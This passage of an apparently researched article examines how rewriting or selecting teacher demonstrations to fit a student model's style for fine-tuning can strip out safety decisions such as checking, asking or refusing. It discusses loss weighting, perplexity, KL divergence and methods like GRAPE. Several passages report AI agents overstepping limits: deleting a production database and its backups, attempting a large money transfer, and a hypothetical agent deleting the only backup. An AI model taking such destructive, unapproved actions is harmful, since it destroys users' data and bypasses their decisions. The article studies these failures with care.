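# Rewriting teacher demonstrations in the student model's own words, and whether the safety decisions survive

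## What a demonstration teaches: wording, content and decision

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. After the model's initial training on very large amounts of text, developers shape its behaviour partly by training it on demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate, or with a sequence of actions if the model works as an agent that runs commands and calls tools. Very often another model, called the teacher, writes these demonstrations. The model being trained is called the student, and training it to imitate the demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

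Student models tend to learn poorly from text they would never have written, and can perform worse than if they had been trained on simpler or more familiar answers, a problem researchers call the learnability gap. Developers therefore often replace a teacher's demonstrations with text closer to the student's own writing. This creates a safety problem because a demonstration may also contain a decision to refuse, check before acting, ask or stop. Rewriting can make the text easier to learn by removing either the unfamiliar wording or that decision.

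### A disk-space request

A user might ask a teacher model, acting as an agent with access to a company's server, to free some disk space. The teacher lists the largest folders and finds 40 gigabytes of old archive files. Before changing them, it opens a note in the same folder, which says that the original database is gone and that these archives are the only backup. The teacher deletes nothing, tells the user what it found, and asks whether to move the files to another disk. A trajectory is the full record of such a run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

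| Piece of the teacher's trajectory | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Let me take a careful look at what is using the space." | Wording | Any other opening would leave the run unchanged |
| The command that sorts folders by size; the folder's path; "40 GB" | Task content | An agent that went on to delete the files would need these too |
| Opening the note before touching the files | Decision content (check) | Without this step the agent never learns what the files are |
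| "These archives are the only backup." | Decision content (reason) | It is a fact about the task, but also the ground for stopping |
| Ending the run with a question and no delete command | Decision content (stop, ask) | The user, not the agent, now settles what happens |

Part of the teacher's decision is not to write the delete command. That omission produces no tokens, so a student can imitate only the text the teacher wrote instead. Asking the closing question at that point is the decision, and its phrasing is wording.

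The scenario is invented, but benchmarks include similar ones. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen coding models in sandboxed project workspaces. In one task, the agent must free space on a shared machine by dealing with a single project's stale files. The benchmark scores using a general space-reclaiming tool as harmful, and reading the notes and then relocating the project as safe. Excluding runs in which the model failed the task or refused unnecessarily, 68.3% of runs contained a safety violation on tasks of this kind, where the request is reasonable and there is no attacker. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An agent running on Opus 4.6 also deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database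 and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

### The loss, and what it weighs

SFT uses the same loss as the initial training, on different data, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains. At each position of the response the student receives the prompt and the demonstration's own earlier tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average surprise at the tokens that did come next:

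$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the demonstration's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, $N$ the number of response tokens and $\theta$ the student's weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss, which raises the probability of the demonstrated tokens.

Developers leave the prompt out of the loss because they want the student to answer users, not predict them. For agents, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) also leave out whatever the tools return, as described in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*. In the disk-space run, this means that the teacher's remark about the note counts toward the loss, but the note doesn't. Some developers go further and count only the last assistant turn of a conversation. The step of opening the note would then drop out of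 the loss too, although anyone reading the data would still see it.

Every token that remains carries the same weight, $1/N$. The word "careful" in the opening sentence counts as much as the token that begins the question to the user. *VCORE* (2025) points out that this is a natural default, because a uniform average gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole data distribution. Uniform weighting also treats each token as equally informative and reliable, which is harder to defend.

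Tokens with equal weight in the loss can still change the student by different amounts. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) shows that the gradient of one token's loss with respect to the student's raw scores is the predicted distribution minus a vector with a 1 at the demonstrated token and 0 elsewhere. The gradient for the demonstrated token's score therefore has magnitude 0.05 if the student already gave that token a probability of 0.95, but 0.98 if the student gave it 0.02. Tokens the student gave a low probability move it most, whether they reflect a mannerism of the teacher's or its decision to stop.

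Stock phrases and syntax, however, vastly outnumber the tokens that determine meaning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that fitting the stock phrases and syntax uses up the optimisation budget before the student learns the rarer tokens. This can hold only while the student is still learning the common tokens, because a token it already predicts well contributes almost no gradient. On either account, nothing in the loss singles out a decision.

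### Likelihood, perplexity and KL divergence

Student likelihood is the probability the student assigns to a text before training on it, calculated as the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens. Because this product shrinks with length, researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 2 means the student was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

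Suppose the last token of a four-token reply determines whether the agent asks or deletes a backup. The student gives the teacher's tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the last for "ask", so the reply has a likelihood of 0.036 and a perplexity of about 2.30. Smoothing the wording to raise the first three probabilities to 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, while keeping "ask", lowers the perplexity to 1.87. Keeping the teacher's awkward wording and changing only "ask" to "delete", to which the student gives 0.7, lowers it to 1.41. By this measure, the reply that deletes the backup fits the student better than the smoother reply that asks.

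A longer reply doesn't make the swap easier to detect from perplexity. In a 400-token reply, the same swap by itself would shift perplexity by about half a percent, too little for anyone to notice.

KL divergence compares whole distributions instead of scoring one text. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible next tokens $v$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

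The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that after reading the note, the student puts 0.7 on "delete", 0.2 on "check" and 0.1 on "ask", while the teacher puts 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on the same tokens. The divergence from teacher to student is then $0.1\log(0.1/0.7)+0.3\log(0.3/0.2)+0.6\log(0.6/0.1)\approx 1.00$ with natural logarithms. With the roles exchanged it is about 1.10, so papers have to state which direction they use.

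Measurements on real models show that the tokens a student finds unlikely include both wording and decisions. Li and colleagues tried a training rule that gives more weight to tokens the student already finds probable. The resulting model solved 40 tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, against 54 for the same model with no fine-tuning. From a worked example, they suggest this happened because the favoured tokens were mostly filler and fixed formatting, while the improbable tokens that the rule played down included key agent behaviour as well as style. The rule could well play down a decision to stop too, but they tested only coding skill.

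*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures this more directly for safety, by comparing a model with a copy of itself whose prompt told it to refuse harmful requests. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total KL divergence between the two. Within that 8%, 71% of the tokens were unrelated to safety: punctuation, function words and substitutions that didn't change the decision. The other 29% accounted for nearly half of the set's divergence. The sorting is rough because it relies on a word list compiled by another model, which counts a switch from "The" to "But" as a turn towards refusal. Still, the result supports treating decision content as small and separable, and it shows that a large gap between teacher and student on a token is a poor sign that the token affects the decision.

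In single-turn chat, the point where the model decides is predictable. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that when a model responds to a harmful request, its divergence from a safety-prompted copy of itself peaks within the first ten tokens and fades after about thirty. The disk-space agent decides much later, after several tool calls, at a point that depends on what it finds.

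### Off-policy and off-model

Training is on-policy when the current student model writes the text under the conditions in which people will use the model. Training on any other text is off-policy. Off-model data is a narrower category that includes only text written by a different model.

When a developer gives the student a special prompt, the resulting text can be off-policy without being off-model. Suppose the student handles the disk-space request under an added instruction never to delete anything without looking for a backup, and the developer then trains it on the result with the instruction removed. The text is in the student's own words, so it is not off-model, but it is off-policy because the student would have produced something else without that instruction.

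The LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* had models answer ordinary questions under a system prompt telling them to talk like a pirate, then trained each on its own pirate answers under a normal prompt. The models lost little or nothing on most tests, but did worse on an instruction-following test that penalises the style directly. Training on other models' answers often lowered scores much more, especially on mathematics that needs long reasoning.

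A fixed set of the student's own answers does not stay on-policy either. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI lab Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unmodified answers to a broad set of chat and instruction-following prompts, and its instruction-following declined. The lab suggests that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model, and the stored answers then come from an earlier version of it.

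Off-policy training has another drawback for agents, which Thinking Machines describe in general terms. The student practises in situations the teacher gets into, and these may not be the ones the student gets into itself. For example, a student that never opens the note will never reach the situation in which the teacher decided to stop.

### Kept in the text, learned by the student

Developers have three main ways to make demonstrations easier for the student to absorb. They can gather several answers to each prompt and select the one to which the untrained student assigns the highest probability, as Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) did in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. They can show the student the teacher's answer as a reference and have it write its own version, as Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) did in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model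 Fine-Tuning*. Or they can have the student generate the answers without any teacher text, as Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did in *THINKSAFE*. For harmful prompts, they add an instruction to refuse, and they keep only the responses that a classifier, called a safety guard, labels safe.

Each of these can fail in two places, the training data and what the student learns from it. If $d(y)$ is the decision in a text $y$, and $\tilde y$ is the version of the teacher's demonstration $y$ that ends up in the training set, then the decision survives in the data when $d(\tilde y)=d(y)$, which a person can check by reading. (When the student generates from scratch, there is no $y$, so the comparison is with the decision the prompt calls for.) Checking whether the student learned the decision requires comparing its behaviour before and after training, on new requests that call for the same choice.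 A student trained on a disk-space demonstration that still ends in a question may delete backups as readily as before. A student that was already cautious may also keep asking after a rewrite has removed every question from its training data, so good behaviour after training doesn't prove that the decision survived in the data.

Refusals can stay in the training data without the student learning to refuse. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students trained on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini became less safe. The suggested causes include the student amplifying the teacher's small weaknesses and forgetting its own earlier safety training. However, a judge model graded only 57.2% of the 28,190 refusals as simple ones and 33.1% as "boundary" examples, which try to be helpful and harmless at once, so the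 teacher's decision may already have been unclear in many of the demonstrations.

Fu and colleagues come closer to isolating the problem by training a student on refusals that it had written itself and that a guard had approved. The student still diverged from its safety-prompted copy at the early tokens where it chooses between complying and refusing. They blame the uniform sum in the SFT loss, which spreads the training signal over the whole response. In this experiment, though, they measured a distance between distributions, not the number of harmful answers.

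Counting outcomes can also mislead, because an unsafe action may fail by chance. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an agent that attempted a five-million-dollar transfer and failed only because the account did not hold enough money, which the paper calls "accidental safety". Similarly, an agent that tried to delete the archives but lacked the file permissions would leave the backup as intact as one that stopped to ask.

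## Why a stronger model's answers can make a student worse

Most of the evidence on the learnability gap comes from mathematics, where researchers can easily score a student before and after training. Li, Yue and colleagues named the gap in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (February 2025). They found that students with up to about 3 billion parameters often learned more from a weaker teacher, or from shorter solutions, than from the best demonstrations available.

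### Measuring the learnability gap

Li, Yue and colleagues trained two copies of the same student and compared their average scores, $P$. In one comparison, the first copy learned from long solutions, in which the teacher reflects, backtracks and checks its work, and the second from short ones. In the other, the copies learned from a large and a small teacher:

$$\Delta_{\text{long}} = P_{\text{long}} - P_{\text{short}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{large}} = P_{\text{large}} - P_{\text{small}}$$

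A negative value means that the supposedly better demonstrations produced the worse student.

The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The large teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with 72 billion parameters, and the small one was the 3-billion-parameter version of the same model. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote the long solutions and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones. Li, Yue and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers in a pair had solved, so the two copies of a student trained on the same questions with correct answers. They tested the students on five mathematics benchmarks, from school arithmetic to olympiad problems.

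The smallest students scored a few points lower on average after training on long solutions than on short ones, while a 32-billion-parameter student gained more than ten points from the long ones. Among small models, the gap was wider for base models, which have had only their initial training, than for instruct models, which have also been trained to follow instructions. It was narrower for models specialised in mathematics. Earlier training on worked solutions may therefore make a teacher's solutions easier to learn from, although the specialised models' greater knowledge of mathematics could also explain their narrower gap.

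Li, Yue and colleagues compared how highly each student ranked various tokens before and after training. The tokens whose rankings changed most were largely stylistic, such as "wait", "but" and "let". This shows that the students' style changed, but not that the change lowered their scores.

Their remedy, Mix Distillation, was to add one long solution to every four short ones, or one solution from the large teacher to every four from the small teacher. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on the mixture of long and short solutions scored more than 8 points higher on both MATH and a second competition benchmark than the same student trained only on long solutions.

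### What later work found about the gap

Much of the remedy's advantage seems to have come from a difference in batch size, the number of examples used for each update to the weights. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran the experiments with the original code and data and found that the mixed runs used a batch size of 20 and the ordinary runs only 2, so the ordinary runs made ten times as many updates. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter student with the larger batch size in every condition, the large teacher's solutions worked as well as the mixture that included them, or better.

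They also compared the results with the student's score before any training, which the original study had not done. In most configurations, training on either teacher's solutions made the student worse at mathematics, so the demonstrations that seemed better in the original comparison had often just done less harm.

Training on a stronger model's demonstrations can lower a student's score substantially, even when every demonstration is correct. On a puzzle that involves counting objects, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 82% before training and between 40% and 56% afterwards, depending on which of four teachers it learned from. But on a multi-step arithmetic task, the same procedure with the largest teacher raised a much smaller student's score from 27% to 89%.

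Kajitsuka and colleagues then tested reasoning puzzles on which the teachers far outscored the students, and training usually helped. Among the tasks where it helped, small students did better with the smaller teacher on 8 of 11, but with the short-solution teacher on only 2 of 10. When one teacher was much better at a task, its students did as well or better at every size, mainly because it had solved more of the training problems and so supplied more examples. In a bracket-closing task, for instance, the large teacher supplied 90 correct solutions and the small one 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. Using only the problems both teachers had solved cut the difference to 3.25 points. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the counts are rough.

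The amount of training data also matters. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, trained nine models on increasing numbers of long solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 solutions, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 50% to 45%. After 16,000, the Qwen model was well above its original accuracy. A half-billion-parameter model never regained its original 14%, and scored 11% after 220,000 solutions. So for larger students, part of the gap disappears with more training data.

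At that early stage, the students had mostly learned the surface of the teacher's reasoning. The share of Qwen answers containing self-reflection rose from under 5% to about 75% after the first 8,000 solutions. On simple arithmetic expressions, a 7-billion-parameter student's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600 while its accuracy dropped by 30%. The answers often repeated "wait" and restated the same equations, but still contained the same kinds of mistakes. After 64,000 solutions, the students' self-checking had begun to work.

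A student can therefore learn the phrases that go with checking long before it learns to check. Luo and colleagues tested only mathematics, but an agent trained on a few cautious trajectories could plausibly fail the same way. It might say it will look carefully, then delete the archives without opening the note.

The problem persists with newer, stronger teachers. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared teachers by training students on 8,100 successful trajectories from each, all on the same set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the teachers at solving tasks itself, but its trajectories produced the weakest students. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the benchmark CL-bench, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of all the students. A mid-ranked teacher's student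 scored 22.8. Kimi-K3's student copied the length of its teacher's reasoning but not its accuracy.

None of this settles why the damage happens. Kajitsuka and colleagues list forgetting, an unfamiliar style, a shift in the kind of text, and solutions of lower quality than the student's original training data as possible causes. They found that runs with fewer updates did less damage. That is consistent with the student drifting too far from a well-tuned starting point, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

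### Four explanations for the damage

The LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* (May 2026) tested possible causes more directly. Students trained on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of everyday chat requests, and then attempted 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Most of the training used LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights fixed.

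The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test answered with a single token, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and olympiad problems, which need long reasoning, and within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder levels. Removing the few mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference, so the students hadn't simply learned bad mathematics from the teacher's examples.

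Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made the Qwen students worse, even though both models are stronger than those students, so imitating a weaker teacher can't explain all of the damage. It may explain some, since even from ordinary chat a student might infer how capable its teacher is and adjust its own performance to match. But a line fitted across the teacher-student pairs predicted substantial damage even where the two were equally good. Llama models, which were poor at mathematics and harmful as teachers, drove most of that fit, and without them the correlation fell to 0.389.

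The second hypothesis is that high perplexity causes the damage. If the student assigns very low probability to the teacher's text, training on it might change the weights erratically. Across the pairs, however, perplexity correlated only weakly with the damage. In the post, training students on lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher also did much less harm than training them on the chat answers, even though the lists had higher perplexity.

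The number lists also show a limitation of perplexity itself. If the teacher chooses the next token from a distribution $P$ and the student predicts it with $Q$, the student's expected surprise has two parts:

$$-\sum_v P(v)\log Q(v) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The first term, the entropy $H(P)$, measures how unpredictable the teacher is. Only the second measures disagreement between teacher and student. Suppose each three-digit number is one token, the teacher picks one of the 900 at random, and the student gives each a probability of 1/900. The perplexity is 900, but the divergence is zero and the student has nothing to learn. If the teacher always begins an answer with a word the student gives a probability of 0.1, the perplexity at that token is only 10, but it comes entirely from disagreement. Real number lists don't fit the first example exactly, because models favour some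 numbers. The test is therefore evidence against perplexity as the cause, but not against every kind of mismatch between teacher and student.

The post describes a test of a third possible explanation, that training on foreign text acts like random noise in the weights and so should weaken the model everywhere. A student was trained on an even mix of examples labeled Mode A or Mode B, with the teacher's answers appearing only under Mode B. It later did worse on mathematics with the Mode B label in its prompt, but not with the Mode A label. The same weights produced both results, so general damage can't account for the loss. The Qwen students showed the same difference when all of their weights were trained. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters got worse in both modes, perhaps because it had trouble telling its own answers from those of its teacher, a smaller Llama.

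The remaining explanation, which the post favours, is that the student adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning and reasons badly in it. Qwen models, for example, normally use headings and typeset formulas in their mathematics, but they stopped after training on chat answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which rarely uses them. The post offers five pieces of evidence for this explanation and calls each of them weak on its own.

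The strongest of the five is that the damage is easy to reverse. A small amount of further training on answers the student had written before training on the teacher's usually restored its original performance, even though these answers, like the teacher's, were to general chat requests. A few chat answers couldn't have retaught the student mathematics if it had lost the ability. Letting the damaged student try each olympiad problem up to 64 times also narrowed, but did not close, the gap with the original model.

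In another test, the damaged student continued answers that the original Qwen model had begun. Its performance recovered faster than that of Llama models given the same openings. The Llama models served as a control because an opening contains part of the solution, which would help any model.

Two more results support the same conclusion. In the post, the performance of Qwen models that can answer with or without a separate stretch of reasoning dropped less when they were trained only on plain answers and tested with reasoning switched on. Another experiment put ten examples of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt during training and removed them for the test, so that the student would link the style to the prompt instead of adopting it. This protected two of the larger students fairly well, but was less effective for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a small Qwen model. Examples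 written by a Qwen model never helped. The number lists mentioned earlier are the fifth piece of evidence, since a row of numbers has hardly any reasoning style to copy.

Together, these results make a good case that the student still had much of the ability it seemed to have lost, and that the teacher's reasoning style was interfering with it. The post uses "reasoning style" to cover a model's habits of phrasing, the steps it takes, how it breaks up a problem and what it checks. The student's own earlier answers restore all of these at once, so the results don't show which part did the harm.

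### What this means for rewriting

If a teacher's style causes the damage, putting its demonstrations into the student's style should prevent some of it. The LessWrong post suggests having the student paraphrase the teacher's answers but includes no test of this. Two papers have results that fit the idea. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on reasoning written by OpenAI's gpt-oss made the student worse, which its developers blamed on a mismatch with the student's own way of reasoning. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) kept a teacher's answers but replaced its reasoning with text in the style of the student's model family. Scores on two coding tests rose by 3.7 and 7.1 points, though these results come from single runs and the paper promotes a data service.

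Whether a rewrite keeps the safety decision depends on what the rewriter treats as style. In the disk-space run, the teacher opens the note as a check, and to a student that seldom checks, this step is as foreign as the teacher's phrasing. A rewriter that changes only the wording would keep the check, but one that brings the whole trajectory closer to the student's habits might remove it, and a student trained on that version could well score better on a mathematics benchmark.

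Likelihood can't distinguish these two rewrites, and it doesn't predict very well how much a student will learn. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five students on mathematical reasoning from each of eleven teachers. The table gives their results for one student, Qwen2.5-7B, and six of the teachers. Average surprisal is the logarithm of perplexity, so a low value means that the student assigned the text a high probability.

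| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average surprisal for the student | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 0.83 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 1.36 | 42.7 |

The most likely text wasn't the best to learn from, although the least likely was the worst. Across all eleven teachers, the rank correlation between surprisal and the students' results averaged 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for the teacher's own score was only 0.23. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that a student's loss on a teacher's text before training was a weaker guide than a score based on the gradients the text produces. In an extreme case, a student trained on its own answers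 to school mathematics problems got only 4% right, even though those answers fit it very closely.

Text that the student model rates as highly likely tends to contain little that is new to it. According to *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), choosing reasoning steps by low student loss discards the teacher's most valuable ones, such as an unexpected way of breaking up a problem, because they are unfamiliar to the student. This selection could also discard a surprising decision to stop. Selecting whole answers by likelihood has the same problem.

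Yang, Lai and colleagues propose a measure that allows for some surprise. They rank each token by how many others the student gives a higher probability, then divide the average rank by the average surprisal. A low ratio describes text that the student wouldn't usually write but whose tokens are still among its most probable options. The ratio's correlation with the students' results averaged 0.86.

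At a single token, this measure can reverse the preference that likelihood gives. The earlier student put 0.7 on "delete", 0.2 on "check" and 0.1 on "ask", so likelihood favours "delete". The ratio is $1/0.36 \approx 2.80$ for "delete", $2/1.61 \approx 1.24$ for "check" and $3/2.30 \approx 1.30$ for "ask". A lower ratio is better, so "check" ranks first, "ask" a close second and "delete" last. This happens only because checking and asking are the less usual choices for this student. In a student that already preferred to ask, the same arithmetic could favour deleting. The measure is meant to select text that a student can learn from, and Yang, Lai and colleagues tested it mainly on mathematics, with no safety decisions involved.

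### Restoring the student's style afterwards

The easy recovery in the LessWrong study suggests another approach. A developer could train the student on the teacher's demonstrations unchanged, then restore the student's own style by training it on a little of its earlier writing. This second round of training might also undo what the teacher taught. The study couldn't show whether this happens, because it used the teacher's chat answers to cause damage, not to teach a particular lesson, and measured whether mathematical ability came back.

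Either result is plausible. The Mode A and Mode B experiment shows that a student can keep two ways of answering and switch between them, so its own reasoning style might return without displacing a newly learned decision. But the recovery data come from the student before it learned from the teacher, and training on them pulls the student back towards that earlier version. A later LessWrong post, *how to reduce capability degradation from off model sft*, found that brief retraining on the original model's own outputs often restored capability without bringing back much of the behaviour that training had removed. That is encouraging, but a newly taught habit of asking first might be less durable than the removal of a behaviour.

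The choice of recovery prompts probably matters too. Ordinary chat requests rarely call for a decision about deleting someone's files, so retraining on the student's old answers to them would have little direct effect on that decision. If the developer included requests to free disk space, the old answers would include the student's decisions to delete the archives, and retraining would teach it to delete them again.

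## Choosing the teacher answers the student finds most likely

In February 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced GRAPE, which trains a student on whichever existing answer the student finds most likely. The method raised scores in mathematics, coding and chat. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the researchers who refined the method in 2026 reported testing whether the resulting students refuse harmful requests, so the scoring rule itself is the best guide to the method's effect on safety decisions.

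### How GRAPE works

A model's initial training covers vastly more text than fine-tuning does. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the fine-tuning answers are far from what the model expects, a small dataset can distort what it has already learned. GRAPE looks for the closest answers in four steps:

1. For each prompt, gather answers from several models, or from existing datasets that share the prompt.
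2. Run each answer through the untrained student and record the probability the student gives it.
3. Keep the most probable answer and discard the others.
4. Fine-tune the student on the chosen answers with the ordinary SFT loss.

Scoring takes little compute because it needs one pass through the student per answer and no gradients. It also leaves the set of prompts unchanged, so a request that calls for a refusal stays in the training data and only the choice of answer to it can change.

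It is less clear whether GRAPE corrects for length. Zhang and colleagues write the score as the plain probability of the whole answer, which favours short answers. Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal is in the Steps*, describe it instead as an average per token, as do Yang, Lai and colleagues:

$$S_{\text{total}}(y)=\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}), \qquad S_{\text{avg}}(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\,S_{\text{total}}(y)$$

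The two scores agree when the candidates are equally long. Refusals are often much shorter than compliant answers, so the choice of score can decide whether the student learns from a refusal or a compliant answer.

### The gains in mathematics, coding and chat

The main controlled experiment used UltraInteract, a dataset of about 80,800 prompts in coding, mathematics and logic. Six models wrote new answers, roughly ten times as many as the dataset already had. Zhang and colleagues removed the wrong answers and ranked the rest. They then trained four students on the selected answers and compared them with students trained on the original answers, on answers from the strongest model in the pool (Llama-3.1-405B), or on three times as many answers drawn at random. The table gives average scores on coding and mathematics tests.

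| Student | Original answers | Strongest model's answers | Three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

The paper's headline gains of up to 13.8 points over the strongest model's answers and 17.3 over the tripled data both come from Qwen2.5-7B. The other students gained about 3 to 5 points and 4 to 10 points, respectively.

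Zhang and colleagues also selected from the training data of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, two openly documented model families, which gave them 350,400 prompts with at least two different answers each, about 1.03 million answers in total. They didn't check the answers for correctness, although those taken from preference data had been preferred over an alternative. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 when trained on GRAPE's selection and 33.2 when trained on all 1.58 million available answers. For Qwen2.5-7B the gap was 6.1 points. The fairest comparison is with answers picked at random from the same pool, because only the selection rule differs. GRAPE outperformed random selection by 2.4 to 3.9 points.

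The cause of these gains is less certain than the gains themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that well-matched answers help because they move the student's weights less, but Mistral-7B's weights moved only 0.3% less with the most likely answers than with the least likely (a distance of 8.006 versus 8.029).

They also found that the principle fails at the extreme. When they trained base models on answers from an already fine-tuned copy of the same model, the students did worse than with the original data. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 29.4 instead of 36.8. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the answers.

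### When the most likely text is not the best

*Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Gen-SSD, a method in which the student chooses while the teacher is still writing. The teacher writes 16 versions of roughly the first 4,000 tokens of a solution. The student picks the version with the lowest perplexity, and the teacher continues from there with 8 versions of the next chunk, then 4 of each later one. The developer keeps the finished solution only if its final answer is correct.

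A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained with Gen-SSD averaged 34.9 on five mathematics benchmarks, against 29.0 for ordinary training on the teacher's solutions and 33.1 for the best rival method, which selects among finished solutions. The gain depended on first training the student on 3,000 correct teacher solutions, so that it would learn the teacher's format before evaluating the teacher's text. Without this step, the average was 29.1.

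Choosing low-perplexity text worked better than choosing at random (31.3) or choosing high-perplexity text (27.9). But the student's own solutions had the lowest perplexity of all, and training on them gave an average of only 24.3. Shorter chunks also lowered perplexity, because the student intervened more often, but they produced worse students than chunks of about 4,000 tokens. He and colleagues conclude that the student needs text it can follow but would not have written.

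The passages to which the student assigned low probability often contained speculation, repeated revisions and unproductive reasoning. These may waste tokens in a mathematics solution, but in the disk-space run a second thought might lead the teacher to open the note. Choosing while the teacher is still writing adds another risk, because the teacher has to continue from the student's choice. If the student assigns the highest probability to an opening that goes straight to deletion, the teacher never writes the version in which it finds out what the files are, and a later filter cannot recover that version.

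Likelihood is also a poor guide when the candidates come from very different teachers. When Just, Ko and Jia pooled long solutions from three reasoning models, picking the most likely one did worse than picking at random for a 32-billion-parameter student, and only slightly better for a 7-billion-parameter one. Likelihood was more useful when all the solutions came from the same teacher. They sorted one teacher's correct solutions into three groups by likelihood, and the most likely group produced the best student, consistent with GRAPE. With QwQ-32B as the teacher, average accuracy was 38.2% for the most likely group and 32.0% for the least likely.

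Yang, Lai and colleagues found much the same with 33 candidate solutions per problem from eleven teachers. Their Qwen2.5-7B student scored 46.4 when trained on the most likely solutions and 45.7 when trained on random ones. A smaller Qwen3 student scored slightly lower with the most likely solutions. GRAPE's original experiments used much shorter answers, which may be why choosing by likelihood worked better there.

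### Unlikely answers can help larger students

The size of the student and the length of training also matter. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) gathered two teachers' solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on either the most likely or the least likely solution to each problem.

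After one pass through the data, students of every size scored better with the likely solutions on nearly all of ten benchmarks. After five passes, the two smallest students still did better with likely solutions, but the 7-billion-parameter student did better with unlikely ones on six of the ten benchmarks, and the 8-billion-parameter student on nine. The smallest student seemed unable to use the unlikely solutions at all. On one test problem, it repeated the question and then wrote the same number over and over, while the 7-billion-parameter student worked through to the correct answer.

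These results are suggestive, but they don't isolate the effect of model size. The students came from different generations of Qwen models, and the 7-billion-parameter one was a mathematics specialist. Each five-pass score is also the best of 20 checkpoints, which inflates noisy results on small benchmarks.

Dang and colleagues offer an explanation based on a much simpler student, a linear classifier that learns from a teacher's probabilities. If $w_0$ is the student's starting weights and $w_*$ the teacher's, training ends at

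$$\hat w = w_0 + P\,(w_* - w_0)$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in directions the training data covers. For a small student, it also drops whatever the student is unable to represent. Everything else stays where it started.

A language model is not a linear classifier, but the result suggests two ways a student could fail to learn a safety decision. If selection removes every demonstration of asking before deleting, nothing in the data trains the student to start asking. If the demonstrations remain but are too unfamiliar to the student, a small student may still fail to learn from them.

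### Scores that reward something new

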